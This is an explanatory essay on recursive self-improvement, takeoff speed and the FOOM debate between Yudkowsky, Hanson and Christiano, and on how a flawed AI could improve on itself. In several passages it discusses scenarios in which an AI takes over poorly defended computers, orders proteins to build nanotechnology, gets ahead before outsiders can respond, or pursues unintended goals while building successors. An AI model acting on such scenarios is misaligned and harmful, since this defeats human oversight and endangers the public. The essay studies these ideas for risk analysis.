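# Hard and soft takeoff, FOOM, and whether a flawed AI could build its way to superintelligence

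## The basic ideas of recursive self-improvement and takeoff

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) makes itself or its successor better at finding further improvements. Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Researchers usually discuss the two together because many expect self-improvement to drive takeoff. Once AI systems can do the work of the people who build them, the pace of human work may no longer limit progress. Guesses about how long takeoff would then last range from minutes to decades.

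Part of the concern is about flawed AI, meaning a system that its makers understand poorly, that fails often, or that pursues goals they did not intend. If such a system could build a better AI, and that AI could build a better one still, the initial flaws might not prevent the process from reaching superintelligence.

For most of the past sixty years these questions were speculative, but AI companies now discuss them as practical ones. According to Der Spiegel (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that nobody had yet achieved recursively self-improving systems but that they "could arrive before most institutions are prepared."

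*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) reviews publications since 1965 and finds that most of the terms writers coined for these ideas were never used again. The few that lasted include "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "recursive self-improvement".

### Good's argument

The idea is nearly as old as the computer. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon outstrip us, and to I. J. Good, who described the mechanism in 1959. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs. The version that people quote comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where the mechanism also got its name, the intelligence explosion. The whole argument fits in a paragraph, and in steps it looks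 like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could.
4. Humans designed the ultraintelligent machine. A better designer than humans could therefore design something better than that machine.
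5. The new machine is a better designer again, and so on, until human intelligence is far behind.

Good did not spell out the step from "better than humans could design" to "better than itself". Without it, the machine might design excellent bridges and engines but never a better mind. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing step in *The Singularity* (2010), where he restated the argument as a series of premises.

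There is little to dispute in the definition or in the claim that design takes intellect. People may never build such a machine, and Good's forecast that one would more probably than not exist before 2000 was wrong, but the wrong date doesn't affect his reasoning. The argument is vulnerable at its last step, where the process repeats. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but people have disputed this ever since. The step rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He lists several ways this could fail: intelligence may have an upper limit, returns may diminish so that each generation gains less than the one before, or a more intelligent system may be no better at designing other intelligent systems.

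Chalmers, unlike Good, also specifies that the conclusion holds only if systems use their capacity to build better successors. A system may never do so because of a disaster, because somebody prevents it, or because it is not inclined to.

Good's machine beats humans at everything, but the argument relies only on its ability to design machines. Chalmers restates the argument without the word "intelligence". His version requires only some ability such that having more of it means being able to build systems with still more of it. Programming might be such an ability. A system that was excellent at programming and hopeless at judging people could then, in principle, start the process. Other abilities might or might not rise along with programming. Chalmers thinks this could vary by ability, and that a rise is more plausible for doing science than for being happy. He even allows that the starting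 system could be well below human level overall, as long as it could improve itself or design improved successors, though he adds that humans are still the clearest example of something with that capacity.

Good favoured building an ultraintelligent machine, and his paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building one early. His best-known line is that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often drop that condition. The novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes the line in full in *Technological Singularity*, while Chalmers ends his quotation just before the condition.

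### Self-improvement with and without recursion

A program can improve itself without setting off anything like an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has argued for decades that a takeoff could be sudden, illustrated this in 2008 with an optimising compiler. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a computer can execute. An optimising compiler also rearranges those instructions so that the program gives the same results faster.

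An optimising compiler written in the language it translates can compile its own source code to produce a faster compiler. The new compiler runs faster but has no new optimisations, so when it compiles the same source code, it finishes sooner and produces an identical copy of itself. In Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky imagines a compiler that makes itself 50 percent faster, "but only once".

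Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) compares the compiler's gain to buying a single bond, and a recursive process to reinvesting the interest. Suppose an investor holds $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent interest and puts 80 percent of the interest into more bonds. The holding grows by 4 percent a year, to $100,000 × 1.04^t after t years, because the reinvested interest also earns interest. In a recursive process, each improvement similarly helps to find the next.

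Yudkowsky noticed a flaw in his own example. A compiler might have more possible optimisations to search through than it has time for, so that it stops when time is up and applies whatever it has found. A faster copy would get through more of the search, so running it again would produce a further improvement. If the speed-up is proportional to the amount of searching (an unrealistic assumption, as he grants) and the first run makes the compiler 20 percent faster, the faster copy does 20 percent more searching and finds a speed-up of 24 percent over the original. The next copy reaches 24.8 percent, and later copies approach a limit of 25 percent.

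Each gain here leads to a further gain one fifth its size. Yudkowsky calls the ratio of each further gain to the one before it the multiplication factor, or k. The process sustains itself when k is above 1, but the gains shrink away when k is below 1.

An agent can get better at improving itself and still stall, as the compiler that runs out of time does at a quarter above its starting level. A common definition is therefore too strong. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry on the online forum where much of this discussion has taken place, contrasts an agent that improves linearly with one that improves its ability to improve, and defines the second as gaining exponentially more from each step than from the last. Recursion makes an explosion possible, but whether one follows depends on the size of k.

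The "self" in self-improvement is also misleading, because it suggests a program rewriting its own code while it runs. That is one possibility, but in Chalmers's version each system creates the next, which may be a separate machine built from scratch while the old one still exists. Good also expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, on principles he declined to guess at. The argument requires only that the ability to improve AI increases from one system to the next.

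### How developers make today's models

Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. Such a network is a long series of simple calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, governed by billions of adjustable numbers. The numbers start out random, and the output is gibberish until engineers train the network. For a language model, the training process takes a stretch of text, has the network calculate how likely each possible next word is, compares the result with the word that actually follows, and shifts all the numbers very slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this over trillions of words. Further rounds of training adjust the numbers to make the network more likely to produce answers that people rate highly or that pass an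 automatic check, such as code that runs correctly.

Engineers choose the layout of the network, the data and the scoring method, and the training process sets the numbers. Anyone with access can print the numbers out, but nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code and tell what the model has learned or what it will do. Researchers have worked out what some small parts of some networks compute, but most of the rest is unexplained. This is what people mean when they call a model "not fully understood". Its makers know exactly how they produced it, but they cannot tell from the numbers what it will do in a situation they have not tried, or whether it has acquired a goal they did not intend, so they mostly find out by testing.

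Because models are made by training, an AI trying to improve one would do what human researchers do. It would write better training code, gather better data, run better experiments, and then train a new model. It would have little reason to edit a model's billions of numbers one at a time. Chalmers calls a method of making AI "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. He expected machine learning to qualify, since one can refine the learning algorithm or let it run for longer. Biological reproduction, he observes, produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children.

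### Superintelligence and takeoff

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Miles Brundage (2015) defines the term similarly in his review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Chalmers suggests that a superintelligence must be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Good's ultraintelligent machine is close to being a superintelligence by either definition, so his argument begins about where a takeoff would end. Later writers start with AI at around the human level and ask about the progress from there to superintelligence.

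Soft and hard takeoff differ mainly in how long the transition to superintelligence would last. A soft takeoff takes years or decades, with visible steps along the way. A hard takeoff happens too fast for people to respond while it is under way, which usually means hours to months, though LessWrong's definition starts at minutes. The definitions leave a gap between months and years, but the exact boundary matters less than what people could still do in the time available.

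Good's argument includes no timescale. Each machine could take a week or a century to produce a better one. Chalmers, who wanted a cautious version of the argument, allowed decades for AI to go from human level to smarter than any human, and decades more to reach superintelligence, though he thought "within years" was not unreasonable. To argue for any speed at all, he had to add the premise that such systems would run on hardware much faster than our brains.

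An older argument for a fast takeoff relies on hardware alone. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AIs running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and the whole infinite series is over within four years. Yudkowsky put it roughly like this in 1996 and later marked the article obsolete. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from Good's idea, since machines could get faster without getting smarter, or the reverse. Physical limits would eventually stop the doublings, but Chalmers thinks speed could increase a great deal first, because human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the limit.

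AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, distinguishes recursive self-improvement from hard takeoff, which are also easy to confuse. AI could improve itself recursively but gradually, at least at first. A hard takeoff could happen without self-improvement if human researchers found a change that made one new model enormously more capable than the last.

### The people and the debates

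Three people shaped much of the dispute over takeoff. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the word FOOM to the discussion. It refers to one AI rapidly improving itself until it is far more capable than everything else. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects a more gradual and widely spread process. The two debated in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman, and again in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. MIRI published both exchanges as a book in 2013. Paul Christiano worked on training language models from human feedback at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center. Among researchers who share many of Yudkowsky's worries, he became the main defender of a slower and more continuous takeoff. He and Yudkowsky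 debated the speed of takeoff in written conversations that MIRI published in late 2021.

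## What Yudkowsky meant by FOOM

Yudkowsky defined FOOM in his blog post "Recursive Self-Improvement" on 1 December 2008, nearly three weeks into a debate with Hanson that they later turned into a book. He predicted "a fast, local increase in capability" at some point in the development of AI. By "fast" he meant "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades", and by "FOOM" he meant "way the hell smarter than anything else around". He did not define "local" in that passage, but elsewhere in the debate he used it for an increase that happens inside one AI or project and leaves the rest of the world roughly where it was.

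The definition also requires the AI to produce, in a short time, technology that would take humans decades. Yudkowsky thought this would probably include molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule), and that the AI might get it by ordering custom proteins online from laboratories that deliver within 72 hours. He did not want readers to picture the AI as "a little Einstein" with no robot hands.

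Hanson replied that it might take more than a few mail-order proteins to take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, are already fairly general molecular factories. Hanson said he was only pointing out how much intelligence this assumed: a week-old machine that had done nothing visible except order some proteins would know enough to build an industry more powerful than everyone else's combined. That seems a fair reading of the definition.

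### A level, a process and a speed

Yudkowsky's sentence defines FOOM as a level of ability, although the word sounds like an event. One reader of the debate explained the word as the noise a gas-filled oven makes when someone tosses in a match. A commenter on LessWrong later complained that the definition made little sense, because an AI could reach any level slowly. In the commenter's example, students in the 29th century might make molecular nanotechnology for homework without any sudden burst of progress before then. The commenter wanted the word to refer to the rapid progress itself. Another reader agreed that the definition was terrible but thought the debate as a whole made the meaning clear enough.

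In practice the meaning shifts from post to post. The day after he published the definition, Yudkowsky gave "AI go FOOM" as another name for a hard takeoff, so the term there refers to speed. The foreword to Hanson and Yudkowsky also uses it this way, for AIs that improve their own capabilities very quickly. But Yudkowsky also used the word to describe what a process does, writing that self-improvement should either peter out or "go FOOM". LessWrong's summary of the original post, in *SEQ RERUN Recursive Self-Improvement*, keeps this use, saying that turning a process on itself should "either see it flatline, or FOOM". Yudkowsky also used "collective FOOM" for the future he took Hanson to think most likely, in which many specialised AIs and their owners improve together and the gains spread through the world economy. That improvement is not local, and no single AI becomes far smarter than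 everything else.

Later writers have mostly used "FOOM" for the process. One LessWrong writer took it to mean an optimisation process that optimises itself in an open-ended way, which excludes a compiler that makes itself faster once and then stops. Others distinguished it from "hard takeoff" because FOOM specifies recursive self-improvement as the cause. Yudkowsky was less strict about the cause. He later pointed out that Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human in about two years, because people had improved and simplified the design. He concluded that you don't need self-improvement to get something that looks like FOOM.

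The term "recursive self-improvement" has also widened. In 2008 Yudkowsky reserved it for an AI that rewrites its own thinking algorithms, and he was irritated by people who said that humanity was already improving itself or going through a FOOM. He argued that inventing science is different from rewiring your own brain. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, applies the term "very inclusively", even where humans still do almost all of the work. This wider sense fits systems that people improve by training new models. It also allows recursive self-improvement to be under way for years without anything Yudkowsky would have called a FOOM.

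### The arithmetic of a week

Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's claim as one AI growing, "within roughly a week", from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He put the growth at more than twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings, which would mean doubling about every three hours. He reasoned that there are on the order of ten billion humans, so an AI that could overpower them all must be about ten orders of magnitude more capable than one human. It would also presumably start out far less capable than one human.

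Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right. As Hanson and Yudkowsky record the exchange, he expected some number of years of work to push the AI to a critical point. From there it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude to reach nanotechnology, and by more after that. The short, fast period therefore begins at the critical point, after the years of ordinary research.

The next day he posted *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions without the arguments for them. In it he calculated how long a FOOM might last in serial operations, which are steps that a processor carries out one after another. A processor running at 2 gigahertz, an ordinary speed in 2008, takes two billion such steps a second.

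| Duration | Seconds | Serial steps at 2 gigahertz | Yudkowsky's rounded figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 6.0 × 10^5 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 10^15 |
| Two years | 6.3 × 10^7 | 1.3 × 10^17 | 10^17 |
| One century | 3.2 × 10^9 | 6.3 × 10^18 | 10^19 |

Neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second. At that rate, a brain would need about 380,000 years to take as many steps in a row as the processor does in a week. The comparison overstates the processor's advantage, because billions of neurons work at the same time and one processor step accomplishes very little. Still, it explains why Yudkowsky thought a week could be a long time for a machine.

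Nobody knows how many steps a FOOM would take. Yudkowsky put the possible answers on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase covers the same distance, and didn't assume where on it the true answer lay. A century is only about 5,000 times as long as a week, so the two are less than four tenfold increases apart. He called this a narrow window and concluded that a FOOM, if it happened at all, would probably take less than a week or more than a century. He added that an AI that needed more than a century would lose out to a faster one.

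Yudkowsky called this kind of reasoning an "antiprediction", a claim that sounds bold but only declines to bet on a narrow range of outcomes. His example was a man who thought he had a fifty-fifty chance of winning the lottery because he would either win or not. Telling this man that he will lose takes no special knowledge of lotteries.

But the window between a week and a century is narrow only if the range of possible answers is very wide. Suppose the plausible range runs from 10^12 steps, about eight minutes, to 10^22, about 160,000 years. The window then takes up more than a third of that range on a logarithmic scale, and a FOOM lasting several years would not be surprising. The calculation also assumes that processor speed sets the pace. If the AI has to wait for experiments, people, or proteins that take 72 hours to arrive, those delays tie its progress to human timescales.

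Yudkowsky admitted that this was "a pretty naive version of the timescale story". He had also remarked that a week is 10^49 Planck intervals, which are extremely short units of time from physics. Hanson said he felt like the woman in the Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. His serious objection was that none of this showed how easily an AI could find many powerful improvements in a short time. I. J. Good's argument had the same gap.

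### Why two years would still count

In the same entry in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky concedes that his core argument "does not require one-week speed" and that a FOOM that took two years would still support it. That is about a hundred times longer than a week, and it falls outside the "weeks or hours" in the definition he had given ten days earlier.

His reason appears in the comments, where Hanson objected that if people could see the AI after one year, the world might have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that this was still a local foom, and that "Keeping security for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of." So his claim requires the AI to get far ahead before anyone outside can respond, and two years is short enough if outsiders don't know what is happening.

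Other readers argued about whether a project could keep such a secret. One pointed to Apple, and to the source code of Google and the larger hedge funds. Another asked what the project would do about an insider who threatened to go public unless his colleagues changed the AI's goals. A third doubted a leak would matter, because most people would dismiss a programmer who claimed that some guys in a basement were building a superintelligent machine.

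One commenter observed that the AI might also be the best search engine available. Anything it does visibly is probably something that at least some people want. I think this gives Yudkowsky a stronger answer to Hanson than secrecy does, because even a public project can be hard to stop when customers depend on it. The two years then have to be shorter than the time people need to agree that there is a danger and act on it, which could take much longer than noticing the AI.

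### Three questions in "hard or soft"

Yudkowsky noticed that most people who rejected his scenario objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local". Both kinds of critic tend to end up on the soft side of the debate. The label "hard or soft" combines at least three questions: how long the takeoff lasts, whether capability jumps at some point, and whether one project leaves the others behind.

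A takeoff can be short without any sudden jump in ability. If an AI able to transform the economy took 3 × 10^33 calculations to train, and a superintelligence took 10^34, developers could get from one to the other in a year by increasing their computing power a little over threefold. Each model along the way would be only slightly better than the last, but people would have only that year to adjust.

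A jump can also leave an AI with years of improvement ahead. Yudkowsky described an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that the changes it already has in mind will take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or legally rents a great many. He allowed that ten thousand times the computing power might make it improve only ten times as fast. The speedup would be sudden, but the planned changes would still take five years. Yudkowsky expected the pace to increase further, since every later improvement would run on the larger pool of machines, but that is a separate claim from the jump.

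Yudkowsky did expect jumps, above all when an AI became able to do AI theory as human researchers do, but he did not rule out a smooth approach to the human level. In one scenario that he and Hanson discuss, programmers who only partly understand intelligence gradually push an AI up to average human ability, while the AI contributes little to its own improvement. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree. But he did not accept that this smooth climb could continue well past the human level without an explosion.

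Whether one project gets far ahead depends on how fast it advances relative to the others. If rivals can copy each advance, or use the new AIs to catch up, a takeoff of a few months might leave several projects close together. A project that keeps its advances to itself could build an unbeatable lead over several years. Hanson expected AIs to trade improvements widely, while Yudkowsky expected most improvements to stay where they were made.

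Yudkowsky feared nonlocal fooms too, although people tend to assume that a shared takeoff would be safe. He told Hanson that AIs spread throughout the economy would have no trouble cooperating to cut humans out of their legal systems. Hanson thought that selfish agents could keep up a working economy by spending somewhat more on policing. They disagreed about what many powerful AIs would do to people, not about how fast AI would improve or whether it would improve in jumps.

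### Christiano's economic definition

In 2018 Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff that people could check against economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The four-year doubling has to come first because any four-year period that contains a one-year doubling would normally show a doubling too.

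World output now grows by roughly 3 percent a year, which doubles it in a little over twenty years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, so Christiano's slow takeoff would be far faster than anything in economic history and might be over within a decade. His definition is mainly a test for a jump, since it depends on whether the world passes through a period of very fast growth on the way to an even faster one.

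Economic output is an imperfect measure of what AI can do, because companies take time to adopt new systems and a developer may keep its best models for its own research. Capability could then rise steadily for years while output barely moved, and the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's test. Some researchers therefore prefer to measure the time from the first AI that could transform the economy to the first that is far better than humans at nearly everything.

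The word "slow" is also misleading because it suggests that powerful AI is further off. Christiano argued that the reverse is more likely. In a slow takeoff, AI systems well short of superintelligence are already useful enough to speed up research and attract a great deal of investment, so later systems arrive sooner. If AI is of little use until a sudden breakthrough, it can't provide that help beforehand. A slow takeoff that starts next year and reaches superintelligence in eight years would leave less time than a fast one that takes a month but doesn't start for thirty years.

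### What the argument about flawed AI needs

The argument that a flawed AI could build its way to superintelligence requires improvement that sustains itself across many generations, with each AI building a better one. Of the senses of FOOM, this is closest to the one that refers to the process. The improvement does not have to be fast, since twenty generations lead to the same place whether each takes eight hours or six months. No single generation has to make a large gain either, provided that the gains continue and do not shrink too quickly.

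In Yudkowsky's worst case, which he called the major nightmare scenario, programmers without a fundamental understanding of intelligence build a mind that is "dumber than the researchers" but performs its lower-quality operations much faster. Its multiplication factor k rises above 1, and the mind reaches the level of a very smart human before the really fast part of its improvement begins. The speed of the individual operations makes up for their poor quality, but the whole climb could take years.

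A slower takeoff does make the argument harder to defend in one respect, because the makers have more time to discover that the AI is unreliable or has the wrong goals. Someone who expects the process to take ten years must also explain why the makers would fail to notice these flaws, or would notice and carry on. Their failure to stop needs little explanation if the takeoff lasts only a few days.

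Sustained improvement is itself a demanding condition. In a comment on *What I Think, If Not Why*, a reader called Tim objected that a program may be able to improve only some parts of itself. A machine that learned to remove wasted work from the loops in its own code would gain from this only once, like the optimising compiler. Another reader replied that anything able to learn this trick could learn others, each a little sooner than it otherwise would have. That reader expected the process to get very far but could not say whether it would take days or years, and granted that later improvements might be harder to find and worth less.

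## Why a flawed AI could still build a better one

Before improvement can continue for twenty generations, an AI with serious faults has to build another that is better than it is at building AI. A designer whose ideas are usually wrong can still make progress if something reliably throws out the bad ones, because coming up with changes and recognising which of them are improvements are different abilities. A product can therefore be better than its designer, although people tend to assume otherwise.

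### Four kinds of flaw

"Flawed" can mean at least four things. The AI's makers may have no theory of why it works, its inner workings may be impossible to read, it may often make mistakes, or it may pursue goals its makers did not intend. An AI can have some of these flaws without the rest, and some are much more likely than others to stop it from building a better AI.

Lacking a theory mostly slows makers down. They can't work out in advance which change will help, so they have to try many. One LessWrong reader gave the example of the Montgolfier brothers, whose hot-air balloon flew even though they thought smoke, not heat, lifted it.

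An AI's inability to read its own network is not much of an obstacle either, as long as it improves on that network by training a new one. Human researchers build AI without being able to read their own neurons. Unreadability is mainly a problem for people who want to check an AI's goals before letting it design anything.

Mistakes can stop the process. If an AI writes code that doesn't run, or misreads an experiment and builds on the result, its successor may be worse than it is. But it can make many mistakes and still build a better successor, as long as tests catch all but a few of them.

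Wrong goals do not in themselves make an AI a worse engineer. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats whether a hard takeoff would happen separately from whether it would turn out well, which depends on the AI's goals. An AI with unintended goals may even have a reason to build a more capable one, since more ability helps with almost any goal.

An AI might hold back from building a successor if it could not be sure that the successor would share its goals. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found computer science, could very likely improve himself to superintelligence if he had access to his own source code and could test altered copies of himself. But Yudkowsky allowed that worry about damaging his own values might make von Neumann more cautious. An AI whose only goal is a higher score for the next model would not have this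 worry.

Makers who care about an AI's goals may have to wait longer before they let it improve itself. They might require it to prove that each change to its own design preserves certain qualities, which takes considerable skill in computer science. A project that ignores the problem of goals can start self-improvement with a less capable AI. Yudkowsky expected this to delay a careful project and handicap it against less restrained competitors, even if the careful project had more computers or better researchers. The delay would be smaller if the makers could show that some kinds of change could not cause a catastrophe.

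### The argument from natural selection

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion began with a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. In section 3.10 of his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky argues that an intelligence explosion needs far less. His main evidence is that natural selection produced human intelligence without having any intellect itself. Natural selection consists of random mutations, the reshuffling of genes, and the tendency of some organisms to leave more offspring than others. It has no foresight or model of the world, and it cannot write a paper on computer science. So, in principle, a very simple procedure can arrive at the design of a human-level mind.

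Yudkowsky cites an estimate, which he calls naive, that natural selection searched through between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms before it reached humans. The full search could have been far larger, because life may have begun on a vast number of planets and led to intelligence on very few. Only the inhabitants of those few could make such an estimate, and they would count only the organisms on their own planet.

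Programmers have copied the method in evolutionary algorithms, which make random variations on a design, keep those that score best, and vary them again. They have produced interesting radio antennas, and refined versions work perhaps a hundred times faster than simple ones. But Yudkowsky compares an antenna to a single enzyme. He wrote that anyone who hoped to evolve something like a spider on the computers of 2013 would be "vastly disappointed". Life took about a billion years to reach complex cells.

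Human engineers have tried far fewer designs than natural selection has, yet they have often beaten it. Wheeled vehicles outrun cheetahs, and the Saturn V rocket flew higher than any falcon. Engineers can do this because they understand their problems well enough to ignore nearly all the designs that would fail.

By 2013, search algorithms had not set off an intelligence explosion because they were too crude for the computing power available, and human researchers had not managed it in about sixty years of work on AI. Yudkowsky argues that an AI could fall in the large gap between these two approaches. It could be less clever than a human computer scientist but try many more changes, and it could try far fewer designs than natural selection did but choose them much better.

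As a rough comparison, if a hundred thousand researchers had each tried a hundred ideas a year for sixty years, they would have tried 600 million ideas. The lowest estimate for natural selection is more than 10^21 times that number.

An AI could also use each improvement immediately in the search for the next, which natural selection could not do. The intelligence of *Homo erectus*, an early human species, played no part in designing later mutations. Yudkowsky therefore thought an AI might not need to be much more intelligent than natural selection to build something significantly better than itself. That successor would then apply more intelligence to the next round of design.

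These arguments don't show which AI would start the process. Yudkowsky imagined a frontier defined by intelligence and the number of designs searched. An AI crosses it when nothing before it has both been at least as intelligent and searched at least as many designs. He observed that this happens all the time without an intelligence explosion. He therefore thought the chance that the next crossing would start one was much less than half, but that some crossing in the coming decades was much more likely to do so.

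He based this partly on Laplace's rule of succession, a method for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. After n attempts without success, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of succeeding. After 50 harmless crossings, the next would have about a 2 percent chance of starting an explosion, and the chance of at least one explosion in the next 50 would be almost 50 percent. But the rule assumes we know nothing about an event except its track record, so it gives the same figures for anything that has failed to happen in 50 attempts, including things that are impossible. It therefore adds no evidence that an explosion can happen.

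### How capable the first AI would have to be

Yudkowsky set rough limits on the ability an AI would need to build a better one. His lower limit was an improved optimising compiler or evolutionary algorithm, which he thought would fall well short. His upper limit was the AI equivalent of von Neumann, thinking fast and along many lines at once, which would explore computer science in more depth and breadth than any earlier designers. If even that AI could not build something better than itself, humans couldn't either. This upper limit is still well below Good's ultraintelligent machine.

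His median estimate was that the AI would have to be much more capable than the improved compiler but significantly less capable than the fast, parallel von Neumann. He admitted that this came mostly from ignorance. The range was so wide that he thought the answer was unlikely to lie close to either end. This reasoning resembles his argument about a week and a century, and it has a similar weakness. Nobody has a scale for measuring the distance from a compiler to von Neumann, so it's hard to say what "the middle" would look like.

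Yudkowsky gave a similar answer in 2021. He was confident that an AI well above von Neumann's level could improve itself to superintelligence, and less sure the lower its starting level. He thought people noticeably less able than von Neumann might also manage it in the same circumstances, and that the process might begin with something "in some sense dumber than human". He added that his uncertainty about the lower levels was no reason to think them safe.

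One of his reasons was that an AI's parts might be more modular than a human's and easier to test separately. Programmers take out a piece of software, alter it, and check that it works better before putting it back every day, which a surgeon can't do with a patient's memory.

### Proposing, testing and keeping changes

A made-up example shows how much difference a test can make. Suppose an AI proposes 100 changes to how its makers train the next model. It is a poor researcher, and only 5 of the changes are improvements. Each of these would raise the successor's ability by 2 percent, while each of the other 95 would lower it by 1 percent. If the AI adopted all 100, the successor would be less than half as capable as it would have been with no changes.

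Now suppose that the AI tests each change and keeps only those that pass. The test passes 90 percent of the good changes and 5 percent of the bad ones. On average, the AI keeps 4.5 good changes, which add 9 percent, and 4.75 bad ones, which subtract 4.75 percent. The successor is about 4 percent better, even though 95 percent of the proposed changes, and slightly more than half of those the AI kept, were harmful.

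If the test passes 15 percent of the bad changes instead, the AI keeps about 14 of them and the successor is about 5 percent worse. Gains and losses balance when the test passes about 9.5 percent. The table adds the percentages, which is close enough for changes this small.

| Test | Gain from good changes kept | Loss from bad changes kept | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 5% of bad changes | 9.0% | 4.75% | +4.25% |
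| Passes 9.5% of bad changes | 9.0% | 9.0% | about 0 |
| Passes 15% of bad changes | 9.0% | 14.25% | −5.25% |
| Passes 15%, and each change must pass twice | 8.1% | 2.1% | +6.0% |

In general, the successor is better when

p × a × G > (1 − p) × b × L

Here p is the share of proposals that are good, and a and b are the shares of good and bad proposals that pass the test. G is the gain from a good change and L is the loss from a bad one.

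Better proposals help too, but the quality of the test matters more. With the weaker test, an AI that had 10 good ideas in every 100 would gain 4.5 percent, while one that had 5 would lose. If the test never passed a bad change, even an AI with one good idea in a thousand would make progress, though slowly. With no test at all, more than a third of the AI's ideas would have to be good before it gained anything.

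Tests can also be easier to improve than researchers. In the last row of the table, the AI runs the weaker test twice and keeps only the changes that pass both times. This turns a loss of about 5 percent into a gain of about 6 percent, even though the AI's ideas are no better. The calculation assumes that errors in the two runs are independent. If the test cannot detect a fault, repeating it won't help, and the successor inherits the fault.

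AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, had a nearly ideal test of its play, because the rules of Go settle who has won. MIRI's 2017 *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, by Yudkowsky, describes how the program learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. It reached a superhuman level after three days. It did not need good ideas at the start, because it could adjust itself to favour the moves that led to wins.

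### Mice, cost and the shortage of tests

Yudkowsky raised an objection to his own argument. Mice would have a hard time doing better than chance at modifying mice, and an AI below a certain level might be in the same position. Human scientists would then have to do most of the work of improving it until it could do computer science about as well as they could.

One reply to the mouse objection is that random changes can achieve a lot when a good test selects among them, as when natural selection eventually got from small, mouse-like mammals to humans, though that takes far too long to be of much use to an engineer. A better reply is that developers can train an AI for a particular job, whereas mice did not evolve to do genetics. AlphaGo Zero can do almost nothing that a mouse can, yet it plays Go better than any human. AI research may depend more on general intelligence than Go does, and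 the best evidence on that will come from what imperfect systems already contribute to research. Even if the mouse objection is right, it only means that the AI must start at the level of a competent computer scientist. Such an AI could still be unreadable, make frequent mistakes and have the wrong goals.

The amount of searching evolution did is a more serious difficulty. A computer testing a billion designs a second would need about 30 trillion years to get through 10^30, more than two thousand times the age of the universe. Yudkowsky accepted that semi-intelligent changes might never add up to human-level intelligence without an impractical amount of computing.

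The figure of 10^30 probably overstates the difficulty, because natural selection favoured whatever left more offspring, not intelligence in particular, and most of the organisms were microbes. But nobody knows how large the overstatement is, and a single trial may take an AI far more resources than it takes to produce a bacterium. If the only reliable way to test a change is to train a large model, even a thousand trials may be too many. So natural selection is good evidence that a search for intelligence can succeed without much understanding, but weak evidence that such a search is practical. Human engineering is better evidence of practicality, because engineers have made progress with far fewer trials, though they also understand far more of what they are doing.

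I think the hardest objection to answer is that open-ended research has few good tests. In some parts of AI research, developers can check whether code runs, whether a program has become faster, and whether a model has got better at predicting text it has not seen. It is much harder to tell whether an unfamiliar idea is worth a year of work, or whether a gain in a small model will carry over to a large one. Judging these things may require understanding that the AI lacks, in which case its checks on its own work could be as unreliable as its ideas.

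MIRI acknowledges that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself. Yudkowsky suggested that sceptics might now argue instead that the real world contains many facts that are very hard to learn, even for a fast AI. He wanted them to state this assumption explicitly so that people could watch for evidence against it.

Developers who lack a test for good research might still get a better AI researcher by using cruder tests. Humans can do research even though natural selection never tested them for it. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that much the same genes served for chipping handaxes and later for inventing nuclear reactors. On this view, intelligence has some general pattern, and success at a limited set of tasks can bring much wider ability. Developers would still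 have to find out which tasks have this effect, and evolution offers only one example of success at this level.

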